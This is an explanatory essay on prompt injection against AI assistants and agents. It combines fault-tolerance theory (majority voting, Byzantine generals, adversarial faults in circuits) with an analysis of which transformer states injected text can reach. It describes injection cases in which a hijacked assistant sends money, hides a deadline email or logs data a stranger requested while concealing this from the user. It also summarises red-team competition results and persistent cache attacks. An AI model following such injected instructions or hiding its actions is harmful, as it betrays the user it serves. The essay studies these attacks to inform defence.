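# How many trustworthy internal pathways a model needs to resist adversarial context

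## Prompt injection and the parts of a transformer

Prompt injection is an attack on applications that use a language model, a program that continues a text by predicting what comes next. The attacker puts instructions into text that the model reads, hoping the model will follow them. Suppose a user asks an assistant with access to their mailbox and bank account to summarize an email. The email looks like an ordinary invoice, but halfway down it contains an instruction to send 900 dollars to a certain account before doing anything else. The user would want the assistant to report this strange request, and the attack succeeds if the assistant sends the money instead.

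The attacker needs only the user's email address for this, not access to the assistant. The model receives the company's standing instructions, the user's request, and then the email as what *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) calls "one undifferentiated sequence of tokens". Developers insert markers between the parts and train models to rank the company's and the user's instructions above anything in an email. But the markers are more tokens in the same sequence, and the model learned the ranking from examples, which usually leaves gaps.

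The invoice is a case of indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker's text arrives through a document, a web page or the output of a tool. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the instructions into the conversation. Indirect injection is harder for the assistant in one respect. *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing the security of AI agents, makes explicit that the agent has to finish the user's legitimate job while resisting the hostile text inside it. The agent therefore can't just refuse to open the email. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a less conspicuous version of the email case. A user asks about urgent messages, and a fake marketing email instructs the assistant to mark a message about a critical deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. When the attack works, the user sees a normal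 summary and misses the deadline.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves the goal, but testers count attempts differently. Dziemian and colleagues counted every attempt anyone made against a model, and by that measure attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time. Attackers still succeeded at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios, or 35%. Which figure matters depends on whether the attacker gets one try or thousands.

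An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs or optimizes against a particular defense, usually by studying failed attempts and revising. A static attack is a fixed text that testers reuse on every model. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that static attacks had stopped working on leading models by mid-2025. They say that Milad Nasr and colleagues then used adaptive attacks against twelve popular defenses and raised success rates from almost zero to over 90%. Resisting static attacks is therefore very little evidence that a defense works. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* gives the same reason for making test attacks as strong as possible.

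### Inside the model

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. That vector starts the residual stream at the token's position. The model then applies a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer adds something to the vector at every position. A later layer can cancel what an earlier one added only by adding its opposite.

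Two sorts of component do the adding. An attention head moves information between positions: for each position it computes weights over the positions it may read, and it adds a weighted mix of what it finds there, in processed form. A feed-forward layer works on one position at a time, passing the vector through a small neural network and adding the result. So text in one place can affect the model's state in another place only through attention. Leaving out some rescaling, one layer updates the vector $x_i$ at position $i$ in two steps:

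$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \sum_{h}\sum_{j \le i} a^{h}_{ij}\, W^{h} x_j \qquad \text{and then} \qquad x_i \leftarrow x_i + F(x_i)$$

Here $h$ runs over the heads in the layer, $a^{h}_{ij}$ is the weight that head $h$ puts on position $j$, $W^{h}$ is that head's matrix of learned numbers, and $F$ is the feed-forward layer. The condition $j \le i$ is the causal mask. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so an email that comes after the user's request cannot change the states the model computed for the request. To produce its answer, the model converts the final vector at the last position into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and repeats. The last position can attend to both the request and the invoice.

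A pathway, or route, is a chain of such components that carries information from input text to output. For example, one head might copy information from the invoice's hidden line to the end of the email, a feed-forward layer might transform it, and a head in a later layer might move it to the position where the answer begins. A route is contaminated if the attacker's text can change its value, and clean otherwise.

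At each layer of a transformer, information can stay where it is or pass through any one of the heads, so a model with 32 layers of 32 heads has $33^{32}$ routes, about $4 \times 10^{48}$, not counting the feed-forward layers. That figure is nearly useless for safety, because the routes share most of their components and one corrupted head spoils a vast number of them. A more useful count is of disjoint routes, which share no component between start and end. If each route must have its own head at every layer, this model has at most 32, and even those all write into the same residual stream.

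Researchers have four common ways to test what a component does:

- In ablation, they replace a component's output with zeros or an average value and see what the model can no longer do.
- In attention knockout, they stop chosen heads or layers from reading chosen text, such as the email, and check whether the behavior changes.
- In activation patching, they run the model on two inputs, copy an internal state from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes with it.
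- With linear probes, they train a simple classifier on internal states to find out whether those states carry some piece of information, such as which text came from a stranger (the model itself may make no use of it).

Suppose the invoice influences some of the routes that feed the assistant's answer but not others. How many clean routes does the model need in order to follow the user's instruction? Engineers have theorems that answer questions of this form for circuits and computer networks. There is no accepted number for language models, and it isn't obvious that the question takes the same form for them.

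### Attacks as faults

*Adversarial Examples as an Input-Fault Tolerance Problem* (Galloway, Golubeva and Taylor, 2018) borrowed from fault tolerance before today's assistants existed. In engineering, a fault-tolerant system stays within specification even when some of its subsystems fail. Most earlier work on fault tolerance in neural networks had dealt with internal faults such as dead neurons. The paper proposed treating adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered so that a model misjudges them, as external faults.

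They tested the idea on a small network that reads house numbers in photographs. They trained it once with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and once without, then disturbed 1,000 test images with random noise and with deliberate attacks of growing strength. Besides accuracy they measured the mutual information between the network's prediction $T$ and the true label $Y$,

$$I(T;Y) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid T),$$

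which is the number of bits by which the prediction reduces uncertainty about the label. The most it could reach was 3.2 bits. The network with weight decay started slightly worse, at 2.50 bits against 2.75, but it degraded more gradually. Under an attack that pushed each digit toward one fixed wrong digit, it lost about 0.50 bits at the lowest point, where the other network lost about 0.75.

Both networks tolerated random noise far better than attacks, and anyone counting clean routes has to account for that gap. Random faults occur by chance, whereas an opponent chooses the location and value of an adversarial fault, which computer scientists also call Byzantine, to do the most harm. Prompt injection is adversarial, so evidence that a network tolerates random internal failures does not show that it can resist prompt injection.

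At high strength, the same attack drove accuracy to zero, but the information climbed back to its maximum. The attack had changed each picture so much that it became a reasonable picture of the other digit, and the network read it correctly. A hijacked assistant is loosely similar. When it sends the 900 dollars, every head and feed-forward layer may be computing exactly what it learned to compute, but on text that a stranger wrote. In that case, a theory that counts broken parts would not explain the failure, because no part is broken.

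Five years later FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, applied fault tolerance to whole schemes for making advanced AI safe. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) observes that most such schemes use helper models to train or check a main model. If every machine learning system can be fooled, the main model may be able to fool its helpers. FAR.AI's most striking evidence came from the board game Go. Its researchers had trained a program to attack KataGo, a superhuman player, with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the program won 97% of their games. FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that adversarial robustness would be solved before transformative AI arrives, and a 35% chance that it would never be solved. It therefore favored "fault-tolerant alignment", methods that work even when the models inside them are vulnerable, though it acknowledged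 that the approach needed more work.

The essay also describes an early example of contamination, in a scheme where a model answers a hard question by putting smaller questions to copies of itself. FAR.AI warned that a single adversarial sub-question could "infect" the rest of the tree. Those copies are separate and pass text to each other, whereas the parts of a single transformer share one residual stream and were trained together. Applying the idea to those parts is therefore an analogy until someone shows that its assumptions still hold.

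### Attacks on leading models in 2026

The main public evidence on indirect injection comes from a three-week competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran with AI companies and government institutes. Its 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, of which 8,648, or roughly 3%, succeeded. In most scenarios, success meant that the model both carried out a harmful action and hid it from the user in its final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier, larger contest with a broader task, getting agents to violate their deployment policies. Participants made 1.8 million attacks on 22 models, and over 60,000 succeeded, a similar overall rate.

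Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, because participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Real attackers seldom know that much. But the upper bound applies much better to a single attempt than to an attacker who keeps trying, because successes against every model rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the contest, with no sign of leveling off.

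The models in that contest are no longer the leading ones, and newer models do much better against the attacks it produced. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that some recent Gemini and Claude models fall to fewer than 1% of them. They then built a stronger attacker, a group of 16 AI agents that share notes and have up to 320 tries between them at each of 100 scenarios. They deliberately chose harmless goals. In one scenario, the user books a chemistry tutoring session, and the injected text tries to make the model log a blood pressure reading. A model might refuse a bank transfer because it recognizes theft, but logging a blood pressure reading doesn't look like a crime. If the model logs it, it has followed the stranger's instruction over the user's, which makes the test unusually relevant to the question of clean routes.

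When Gemini 4 Argon was the attacker, no model resisted in every scenario. As the defender, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in 87% of scenarios through the first 150 tries and in 66% through all 320. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 34% to 10%, and three leading open-weight models ended at 1% each. Gemini 4 Argon had resisted in every scenario through 150 tries against attackers built on the weaker Flash models, so its perfect score there was due as much to weak attackers as to its defense.

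These tests covered the models alone, with Google's outside defenses off. A separate test had those defenses on and used a weaker attacking model and scenarios from an older benchmark. In that test, a variant of the method succeeded in 6 of 80 scenarios within 25 queries. That rate is much lower, but not negligible for an assistant that handles email all day.

Anthropic's recent figures are the most encouraging. The Decoder, citing the company's own documentation, reported that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. That is a strong result, but if the scenarios are a fair sample, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2%. On a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against Opus 5 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Claude Opus 5.5, the successor to Opus 5, did as well or better on every injection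 test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Attacks on products have continued despite these laboratory results. In July 2026, four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days, and *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) lists Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser agent, among the targets.

Resistance to prompt injection can depend more on the setting than on the model. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment. In a graphical interface without extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases by the 200th attempt. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one would succeed in 98% of cases within 20 attempts and in practically all cases within 200. Some cases must therefore be much easier to attack than others, and in about a fifth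 of them the model resisted all 200 attempts.

Some of the worst results come from *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), which tested coding agents from OpenAI's GPT-6 family on tasks with physical consequences. Indirect injection succeeded between 82% and 91% of the time in all five configurations. The sample may be small, since the exact percentages match nine and ten successes out of eleven. Even so, the result would be hard to attribute to chance.

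There is also little sign that capability alone will fix the problem. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of agents at work, attackers compromised 19.6% of runs on average. They succeeded in 26.3% of runs with GPT-5, 12.6% with the newer GPT-5.4 and only 8.4% with the small GPT-5-Nano. Perhaps the small model sometimes fails to carry out the attacker's task, which would lower its score without making it better defended. Rankings across companies are even less reliable. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) advises caution about them because Shade, the automated attacker that Gray Swan uses, was trained against Claude models. Other companies' models may therefore look safer on such a test than they would against an attacker trained on them.

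The competition gives clearer evidence of the weaknesses the models share than of which model is best. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed the attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, between 44% and 81% of them worked on each of the other models. One family of 63 nearly identical texts, which present the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. Models from different companies can evidently be vulnerable to the same attacks, probably because of how they all learn to follow instructions. The competition judged only what the models did and what they told the user, and Dziemian and colleagues leave open whether probes on a model's internal states could catch attacks that its final reply conceals.

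## How many redundant parts reliable computation needs

The theory of redundancy began with unreliable hardware. Early computers contained thousands of vacuum tubes, any of which could give a wrong output. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, von Neumann (1952) asked whether a dependable machine could be built from such parts. He worked with gates, components that read a few bits and output one. He assumed the simplest kind of random fault, in which each gate errs with the same small probability $e$, independently of the others.

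Without correction, errors accumulate. Von Neumann's example is a memory cell that keeps one bit by passing it around a loop through a gate. Each trip flips the bit with probability $e$, so the bit's advantage over a coin toss is multiplied by $1-2e$. With $e = 0.01$, the bit is right only about 57% of the time after 100 trips, and it eventually has no connection with the stored value.

### Majority votes against random faults

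The remedy is to build three copies of the circuit and feed their outputs into a majority gate, which outputs whichever value at least two of its three inputs share. Suppose each copy errs with probability $p$, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if exactly two copies err, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do:

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3p^2 - 2p^3.$$

The majority gate is unreliable too. The final output is wrong if the majority is wrong and the gate works, or if the majority is right and the gate errs. Adding the two cases gives the new error rate:

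$$p' = (1-e)(3p^2-2p^3) + e\,(1 - 3p^2 + 2p^3) = e + (1-2e)(3p^2 - 2p^3).$$

If majority gates err 1% of the time and copies of a circuit are wrong 10% of the time, a vote among three copies lowers the error rate to 3.7%. Feeding three such votes into another majority gate lowers it to 1.4%, a third round lowers it to 1.06%, and more rounds bring it no lower than about 1.03%. It can't go below 1%, because the last gate errs that often whatever its inputs are. Each round triples the hardware, so three rounds take 27 copies of the original circuit.

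Voting helps only if the gates are good enough to begin with. An error rate that the formula leaves unchanged satisfies $p' = p$, and one solution is always $p = 1/2$, where the output is a coin toss. Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, divides out that solution, which leaves

$$(1-2e)p^2 - (1-2e)p + e = 0.$$

This quadratic has two distinct real solutions only if $(1-2e)^2 > 4e(1-2e)$, which simplifies to $e < 1/6$. Below that threshold, one solution lies a little above $e$, and repeated voting moves any starting error rate under 1/2 toward that solution. At or above the threshold, the only error rate that voting leaves unchanged is 1/2. With $e = 0.2$ and the same copies as before, the error rate rises from 0.1 to 0.217, 0.272 and then 0.309 in three rounds of voting, and further rounds keep raising it toward 1/2.

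All of this depends on the copies erring independently. If the three copies always made the same mistakes, the majority would be wrong as often as a single copy, and the voting gate's own errors would raise the error rate from 10% to 10.8%. Von Neumann acknowledged that real components don't fully meet his assumption.

The figure of 1/6 is also specific to three-input gates. Von Neumann's own proof that a network of majority gates could carry out any computation, not just preserve a bit, needed $e$ below 0.0073. Later work closed much of that gap for formulas, which are tree-shaped circuits where each gate's output feeds only one other gate. Unger (2007) recounts in *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* that Hajek and Weller established 1/6 as the exact limit for formulas of three-input gates, and that Evans and Schulman found the limit for every larger odd number of inputs.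 Their formula gives about 23% for five-input gates. Unger proved that the limit for two-input gates is about 8.9%. Even in this simple setting, a designer has to know what the gates are to know what error rate is tolerable.

The amount of redundancy needed varies even more than the threshold. Von Neumann's tripling scheme multiplies the hardware by three for every step of the computation. For a computation 160 steps deep, this means about $2 \times 10^{76}$ times as many gates, which he compared with the number of electrons in the universe. His second design, multiplexing, carries each signal on a bundle of parallel lines and needs far fewer gates. According to *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (Tan, Ho and Chuang, 2024), simulating a perfect circuit of $N$ gates with a final error rate of $\delta$ multiplies the number of gates by a factor proportional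 to $\log(N/\delta)$. Von Neumann argued for this factor, and Dobrushin and Ortyukov later made the argument rigorous.

For some functions a logarithmic factor is also the least that will do, and a rough argument shows why. Consider parity, which is 1 if an odd number of the input bits are 1, so that flipping any single bit changes the answer. Suppose $m$ gates read a particular bit. With probability of at least $e^m$, the gates err in just such a way that the rest of the circuit receives what it would have received if the bit had been the opposite, and the answer comes out wrong. If there are $s$ input bits, the chance of this happening to at least one of them is roughly $s e^m$, which stays small only if

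$$m > \frac{\log s}{\log (1/e)}.$$

With $e = 0.01$, a million bits need about four readers each, and a trillion bits need about seven. The argument assumes independent faults at a fixed rate, gates with a limited number of inputs, and a function whose answer can change when any one of its many input bits flips. It does not apply to a function that depends on only a few bits.

Evans and Schulman proved a different lower bound, which comes closer to a count of routes. It is based on how much information about an input bit can get through a noisy circuit. In Sun's account, each gate passes on at most a fraction $c = (1-2e)^2$ of the information, and the total that reaches a set of output wires is at most the sum of $c^{L}$ over all routes from the input, where $L$ is the number of gates on the route. Suppose gates err 10% of the time and every route runs through ten gates. Each route can then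 carry at most about 0.012 bits, so it takes 87 routes for the limit to reach one bit. These routes may share gates, so this is a much weaker requirement than 87 disjoint routes. If gates err 1% of the time, two routes are enough for the limit to reach one bit. The result also implies that a reliable circuit must be deeper than a noiseless one by a constant factor, and that three-input gates can't support reliable computation if they err more than about 21% of the time.

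### Faults that an opponent chooses

If a machine has 10,000 gates that each err 1% of the time, about 100 of them are wrong at any moment, and a good design tolerates these errors because they are scattered. An opponent could make the output wrong by corrupting only the final gate, so error rates are the wrong measure for adversarial faults. Theorists instead assume that the opponent knows the whole design, controls at most $t$ components, and uses those components to do as much damage as possible. The number of redundant parts needed then depends on what a corrupted component can do.

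Suppose a sender transmits one message to one receiver along several disjoint routes, and an opponent controls up to $t$ of them. If the opponent can only block the message, $t+1$ routes are enough, because at least one copy arrives and every copy that arrives is true. If the opponent can replace the message with a false one, the receiver needs $2t+1$ routes and a majority vote, so that at least $t+1$ true copies outnumber at most $t$ false ones.

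With only $2t$ routes, the opponent can force a tie in which half the routes deliver "summarize the email" and half deliver "send the money". The receiver would see the same thing if the true message had been "send the money" and the opponent had corrupted the other half, so no rule for reading the messages can be right in both cases. *Perfectly Secure Message Transmission Revisited* (Desmedt and Wang, 2018) cites a stronger theorem by Franklin and Wright, which shows that even if routes run in both directions and the receiver accepts an occasional error, $2t$ routes can't bring the chance of error much below one half when there are many possible messages.

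Return routes do let the sender use fewer forward routes. Desmedt and Wang show that as few as $t+1$ forward routes can be enough if there are enough separate return routes to make $2t+1$ in total. For $t = 1$, that means two forward routes and one return route. The receiver reports what arrived on each forward route, and if the two disagree, the sender can work out which one is corrupted and use the other. The protocol relies on secret random keys, so a small chance of failure remains. In *Perfectly Secure Message Transmission* (1993), Dolev, Dwork, Waarts and Yung had earlier found how many routes a network needs if the message must also stay perfectly secret. Secrecy adds little here, because an attacker who injects instructions isn't trying to read the user's request. Return routes aren't available, at least within a transformer's single pass over its input, because the causal mask stops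 later positions from sending anything back to the request.

The requirement rises again when several parties have to agree. *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, the 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease that gave Byzantine faults their name, describes generals camped around a city who can communicate only by messenger. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, and some of the generals, possibly including the commander, are traitors. All loyal lieutenants must follow the same order, and if the commander is loyal, that order must be the one he sent.

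Three generals can't manage this if one of them is a traitor. Suppose Lieutenant 1 receives the order to attack, but Lieutenant 2 tells him that the commander said to retreat. If Lieutenant 2 is lying, the commander is loyal and Lieutenant 1 must attack. But the commander may instead be the traitor and have given them different orders. Lieutenant 1 hears the same words in both cases, so he must attack in both. By the same reasoning, Lieutenant 2 must obey his order to retreat. So when the commander is the traitor, one loyal lieutenant attacks while the other retreats. Lamport and colleagues warn readers to distrust informal arguments like this one, since equally plausible ones have turned out to be wrong, but this result has a rigorous proof.

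A fourth general solves the problem. Each lieutenant tells the other two what order he received, and each follows the majority of the three orders he has. If one lieutenant lies, the other two still have two true reports out of three. If the commander lies, all three lieutenants are loyal and end up with the same three reports, so they make the same decision. In general, at least $3t+1$ generals are needed to agree despite $t$ traitors. If $3t$ were enough, three generals could solve the three-general problem by each simulating $t$ generals, but that problem has no solution.

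For $t = 2$, the three requirements are 3, 5 and 7:

- A receiver needs three disjoint routes if the opponent can silence two of them, because one is left.
- If he can falsify two, the receiver needs five, so that three true messages outvote two false ones.
- Seven parties are needed for agreement if two of them are traitors and their messages carry no signatures.

The middle number best fits the invoice example from the previous section. The user's request is the sender's message, the position where the answer begins is the single receiver, and the attacker can make a contaminated route carry something false. The model has no internal counterpart to several lieutenants who must all reach the same decision. $3t+1$ would matter more to a company that runs several separate assistants and requires them to agree before making a payment.

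Signatures greatly reduce the redundancy needed. If nobody can forge or alter a signed message without detection, a traitor who relays an order can at worst drop it. Lamport and colleagues show that the loyal generals can then agree despite any number of traitors, provided that the loyal ones can still reach each other through loyal messengers. For a single receiver, a faulty route can block a signed message but can't falsify it undetected, so $t+1$ routes are enough again. A model that could reliably check an unforgeable mark on the user's words would need only one clean route from them. The markers that developers now insert around the user's text don't meet that condition.

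### Gates that pass on the wrong input

Sending messages along routes is simpler than computation, where each component combines what it receives. If an opponent can make a corrupted gate output anything, no amount of redundancy protects a circuit with a single output, because the opponent can corrupt the last gate. Haeupler and Resch (2018), in *Coding for Interactive Communication with Small Memory and Applications to Robust Circuits*, explain that von Neumann's model has a milder version of the same limitation, since no circuit can be more reliable than its final gate. Kleitman, Leighton and Ma avoided this limitation in the 1990s by studying a weaker kind of fault.

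In a short-circuit fault, a bad gate passes on one of its inputs instead of computing its output. The opponent chooses which one, and the choice can change with each input to the circuit. An AND gate, for example, should output 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. If it receives 0 and 1, it should output 0, but a short circuit can make it output 1. If both inputs are 0, or both are 1, the bad gate still gives the right answer. Redundancy can therefore protect even the last gate by ensuring that its inputs agree.

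For example, three AND gates can replace one and survive any single fault. Two of them each compute the AND of the original inputs, and the third takes the AND of their outputs. If the third gate is faulty, the answer is still right because its two inputs agree. If one of the first two wrongly outputs 1, the other still outputs 0, and so does the third. Replacing each gate with a copy of this three-gate arrangement triples the number of gates and doubles the number of faults needed to cause an error, so nine gates survive any three faults and 27 survive any seven.

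Kleitman, Leighton and Ma protected whole circuits against a fixed number of faults, and more cheaply than by replacing every gate this way. Braverman, Efremenko and colleagues (2018), in *Optimal Short-Circuit Resilient Formulas*, summarize the cost. To survive any $f$ faults, a circuit of $S$ gates grows to a size of the order of

$$f S + f^{\log_2 3},$$

where the exponent is about 1.6. The number of tolerable faults is fixed in advance, however, so in a large circuit it may be a tiny share of the gates.

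In 2012, Kalai, Lewko and Rao limited the bad gates by proportion instead of by number. They showed how to convert any formula into one that gives the right answer as long as an opponent corrupts fewer than 1/6 of the gates on every path from an input to the output. The new formula is larger, but its size is only polynomial in the size of the old one. This 1/6 is unrelated to von Neumann's, which is the probability that a gate errs by chance.

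Their method turns the formula into a conversation between Alice and Bob. Alice holds an input for which the formula outputs 0, Bob holds one for which it outputs 1, and they want to find a bit where their inputs differ. They start at the output gate and work backward. At an AND gate, Alice names an incoming wire that carries 0 for her input, and at an OR gate, Bob names one that carries 1 for his. They end at an input bit on which they differ. A short-circuited gate corresponds to a corrupted message, so a protocol that tolerates corrupted messages can be converted back into a formula that tolerates short-circuited gates. Kalai, Lewko and Rao had a protocol that tolerated corruption of just under 1/3 of the messages, but converting it back into a formula halved that tolerance.

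Braverman and colleagues avoided the loss by counting each speaker's corrupted messages separately. In their scheme, each message points back to the speaker's last message that got through, so the true messages form a growing chain, which they compare to a blockchain. The resulting formulas tolerate errors as long as fewer than 1/5 of the gates on every path are bad, and their size again grows only polynomially.

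They also proved that 1/5 is the best possible unless the formula grows exponentially. Their proof uses parity and relies on the same kind of tie that makes $2t$ routes insufficient. If the conversation is short, an opponent who can corrupt 1/5 of the messages in each direction can make one speaker receive exactly the same messages in two cases that require different answers. An exponentially larger formula can exceed this limit because both speakers can send their entire inputs in a heavily protected form.

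The limit applies to each path separately, so the total number of bad gates is almost no guide to whether the guarantee holds. Take a resilient formula in the shape of a full tree, ten gates deep, with 1,023 gates. If an opponent corrupts all 512 gates in the layer that reads the inputs, half the formula is bad, but each path contains only one bad gate out of ten, so the guarantee holds. If the opponent instead corrupts only the output gate and two consecutive gates leading into it, just 0.3% of the formula is bad, but every path through those three gates is 30% bad, so the guarantee fails.

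The 1/5 limit doesn't carry over directly to a transformer, where every later layer can read what an attention head writes to the residual stream. The theorem covers formulas built for the purpose out of AND and OR gates, with each output going to only one place. If the limit did apply, a model with 32 layers could tolerate six bad heads on each route. A head that reads the invoice when it should read the user's request somewhat resembles a short-circuited gate, since it passes on the wrong one of the things it could have read. But Haeupler and Resch found that extending the approach from formulas to general circuits puts stricter demands on the conversation. A more serious problem is that the theorem assumes correct inputs and counts bad gates, while a hijacked assistant may have no parts that correspond to bad gates.

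### The corrupted vote counter

The weak point of majority voting is the component that counts the votes. This hardly matters when faults are random, because the counter is one small part among thousands and adds only its own error rate $e$, but an adversary would target it. Three copies of a circuit satisfy the $2t+1$ rule for one fault, but if they all feed a single majority gate, an adversary can control the answer by corrupting that gate. The rule depends on the receiver, in this case the majority gate, being sound.

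One option is to put the vote counter where the attacker can't reach it. Lamport and colleagues note that a system's users can do the voting themselves, outside the machine. A simple, separate program could also compare the outputs, as long as the attacker's text can't influence it. Another option is to give every component its own counter, but a corrupted source may then send different values to different counters. Making the counters agree is the generals' problem again, which requires $3t+1$ components to tolerate $t$ faulty ones. Each component would also reach its own decision, whereas an assistant has to produce a single output, such as whether to transfer the money.

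The copies could also act on the output directly, without a vote counter, so that the sound majority overpowers the corrupted minority. Three people pushing a door one way will beat two pushing the other way. This works only if no copy has much more influence than another or can stop the others from acting. On a shared processor, for instance, one corrupted copy could run forever and prevent the rest from answering. Nobody can guarantee that such a design works without specifying exactly what the opponent can and can't do.

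The residual stream of a transformer resembles the door more than the majority gate, because it adds up whatever its components write. If three clean routes each contribute +1 toward the user's instruction and two contaminated ones each contribute −1, the sum favors the user. But if one contaminated route contributes −10, it outweighs the three clean ones. The $2t+1$ rule assumes that every route counts equally, which a plain sum doesn't guarantee.

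Von Neumann's multiplexing removes the single counter by spreading the vote over the whole machine. Each wire becomes a bundle of $N$ wires that should all carry the same bit, and each gate becomes $N$ gates, each of which takes one wire from each incoming bundle. In the version he worked out in full, a bundle counts as 1 if at least 93% of its wires carry a 1, as 0 if at most 7% do, and as a malfunction otherwise.

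Errors still build up as bundles pass through gates, so each computing stage needs a restoring stage after it. In the simplest version, every wire splits into three, a fixed shuffle scatters the copies, and $N$ majority gates each take a vote of three of them. If a fraction $a$ of the wires were wrong and the shuffle has scattered them well, the fraction wrong afterward is about $3a^2 - 2a^3$, the same expression as for a single vote. A bundle with 7% of its wires wrong comes out with about 1.4% wrong, before counting any new errors from the gates. Each gate controls only one wire of the bundle, so no single gate matters much. Gács (1986) states the general principle that stored information decays, so a reliable machine has to maintain it actively, which takes massive parallelism.

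The bundles have to be large. Von Neumann calculated the sizes for a version built from NAND gates (an AND gate with its output reversed), which can work only if the gates err less than about 1.07% of the time. If they err 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 1,000 wires still malfunctions in about 3% of operations, while a bundle of 10,000 malfunctions in between one and three operations in ten billion. For a computer with 2,500 tubes to run eight hours between errors, he estimated that each wire would have to be replaced by a bundle of 14,000. Reliability rises quickly once a bundle is large, though, and 25% more wires would make the same machine about 1,600 times as reliable.

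Something has to read the machine's last bundle and act on it. If a single unreliable gate does this, the machine is no more reliable than that gate. Multiplexing protects everything before this final reading, so the designer must have some other reason to trust whatever does the reading.

The protection also depends on the errors being scattered. Von Neumann warned that without the shuffling, errors could grow instead of canceling out. Suppose 70 wires in a bundle of 1,000 are wrong. After each wire splits into three, 210 of the 3,000 wires going into the majority gates are wrong. If these are scattered at random, only about 14 of the 1,000 gates receive two or more wrong inputs and give the wrong output. But an opponent who knew the wiring would choose 70 wires whose copies met at the same gates. If the wiring let him pair up all the copies, he could make 105 gates give the wrong output,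 so the restoring stage would increase the number of wrong wires from 70 to 105.

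## Which internal states injected text can reach

An attacker who chooses which internal pathways to corrupt does far more damage than random corruption would, so it matters which parts of a transformer the attacker's text can reach. The causal mask determines much of this, regardless of what the model has learned.

Suppose an input has ten tokens. Tokens 1 to 4 are the user's request, tokens 5 to 7 are an email that an attacker wrote, and tokens 8 to 10 are markers that close the email and open the assistant's reply. At the start, each position holds only the vector for its own token, so only positions 5 to 7 are contaminated.

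In the first layer, positions 1 to 4 can't read anything after position 4, so they stay clean. Positions 8, 9 and 10 can read the email, so the attacker can influence all three from this layer on. The feed-forward step doesn't move information between positions. In the second layer, positions 1 to 4 again read only clean states. Position 10 can now pick up the email's content directly or from positions 8 and 9, which may have copied it.

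The same holds in every later layer, so positions 1 to 4 stay clean at any depth. A 32-layer model has 33 states at each position, including the starting vector, or 330 across the ten positions. Of these, 135 are clean: the 132 at positions 1 to 4 and the three starting vectors at positions 8 to 10. The attacker can influence the other 195.

This split depends more on where the attacker's text appears than on how much of it there is. If the attacker had written only token 1, the only clean states would be the nine other starting vectors. Something similar happens in ordinary conversations when the user asks a follow-up question about the assistant's summary. The question comes after the email, so the attacker can influence the model's states for it from the first layer on, even though the user wrote every word of the question.

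The mask's protection also has an exception. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward networks, called experts. If the router selects experts for each token separately, injected text can't affect earlier positions. But *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (2026) describes an alternative that selects tokens for each expert after comparing all of them, and notes that this breaks causality. An attacker's token could then displace an earlier token in the user's request from an expert.

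### Why the output is always within reach

The model predicts the next token from the final state at position 10. A designer could block information in the email from reaching position 10, directly or through other positions, but then the assistant couldn't summarize the email. In *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026) state as a theorem that untrusted text enters the computation of the answer whenever the positions producing the answer give it any attention weight, and that a model giving it none would be useless.

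Even when position 10 reads the user's request, the email affects the reading. A head gives each position $j$ a score $s_j$ and turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

$$a_{10,j} = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + \cdots + e^{s_{10}}}.$$

The attacker's text determines three of the ten terms in the denominator. In the first layer, position 10 computes its scores for the request from clean vectors, so the attacker can shrink the weights on tokens 1 to 4 but can't change their proportions. From the second layer on, the state at position 10 may be contaminated. That state determines each head's query, so the attacker can influence the proportions too.

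No read by the output position is therefore strictly clean, but the stored record of the user's request that it can read stays clean. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the vectors attention heads match against and copy from earlier tokens never change, so a program can store them and reuse them for each new token. The record of the request therefore stays in memory throughout the reply, and the attacker can't alter it but can influence how much of it later positions read.

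Deleting the email from memory after the model has read it leaves its influence in the states computed later. *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV Cache* (2026) shows this with images and input vectors that the attacker has optimized to have a lasting effect. These inputs triggered a chosen output after thousands of unrelated tokens, when the original input was no longer in the context, and even after the system had compressed the conversation into a summary that never stated the attacker's target. When the experimenters rebuilt the stored states without the hostile image, the target never appeared. Rebuilding works because it recomputes positions 8 to 10 from clean text, but it repeats the computation that storing the states was meant to avoid.

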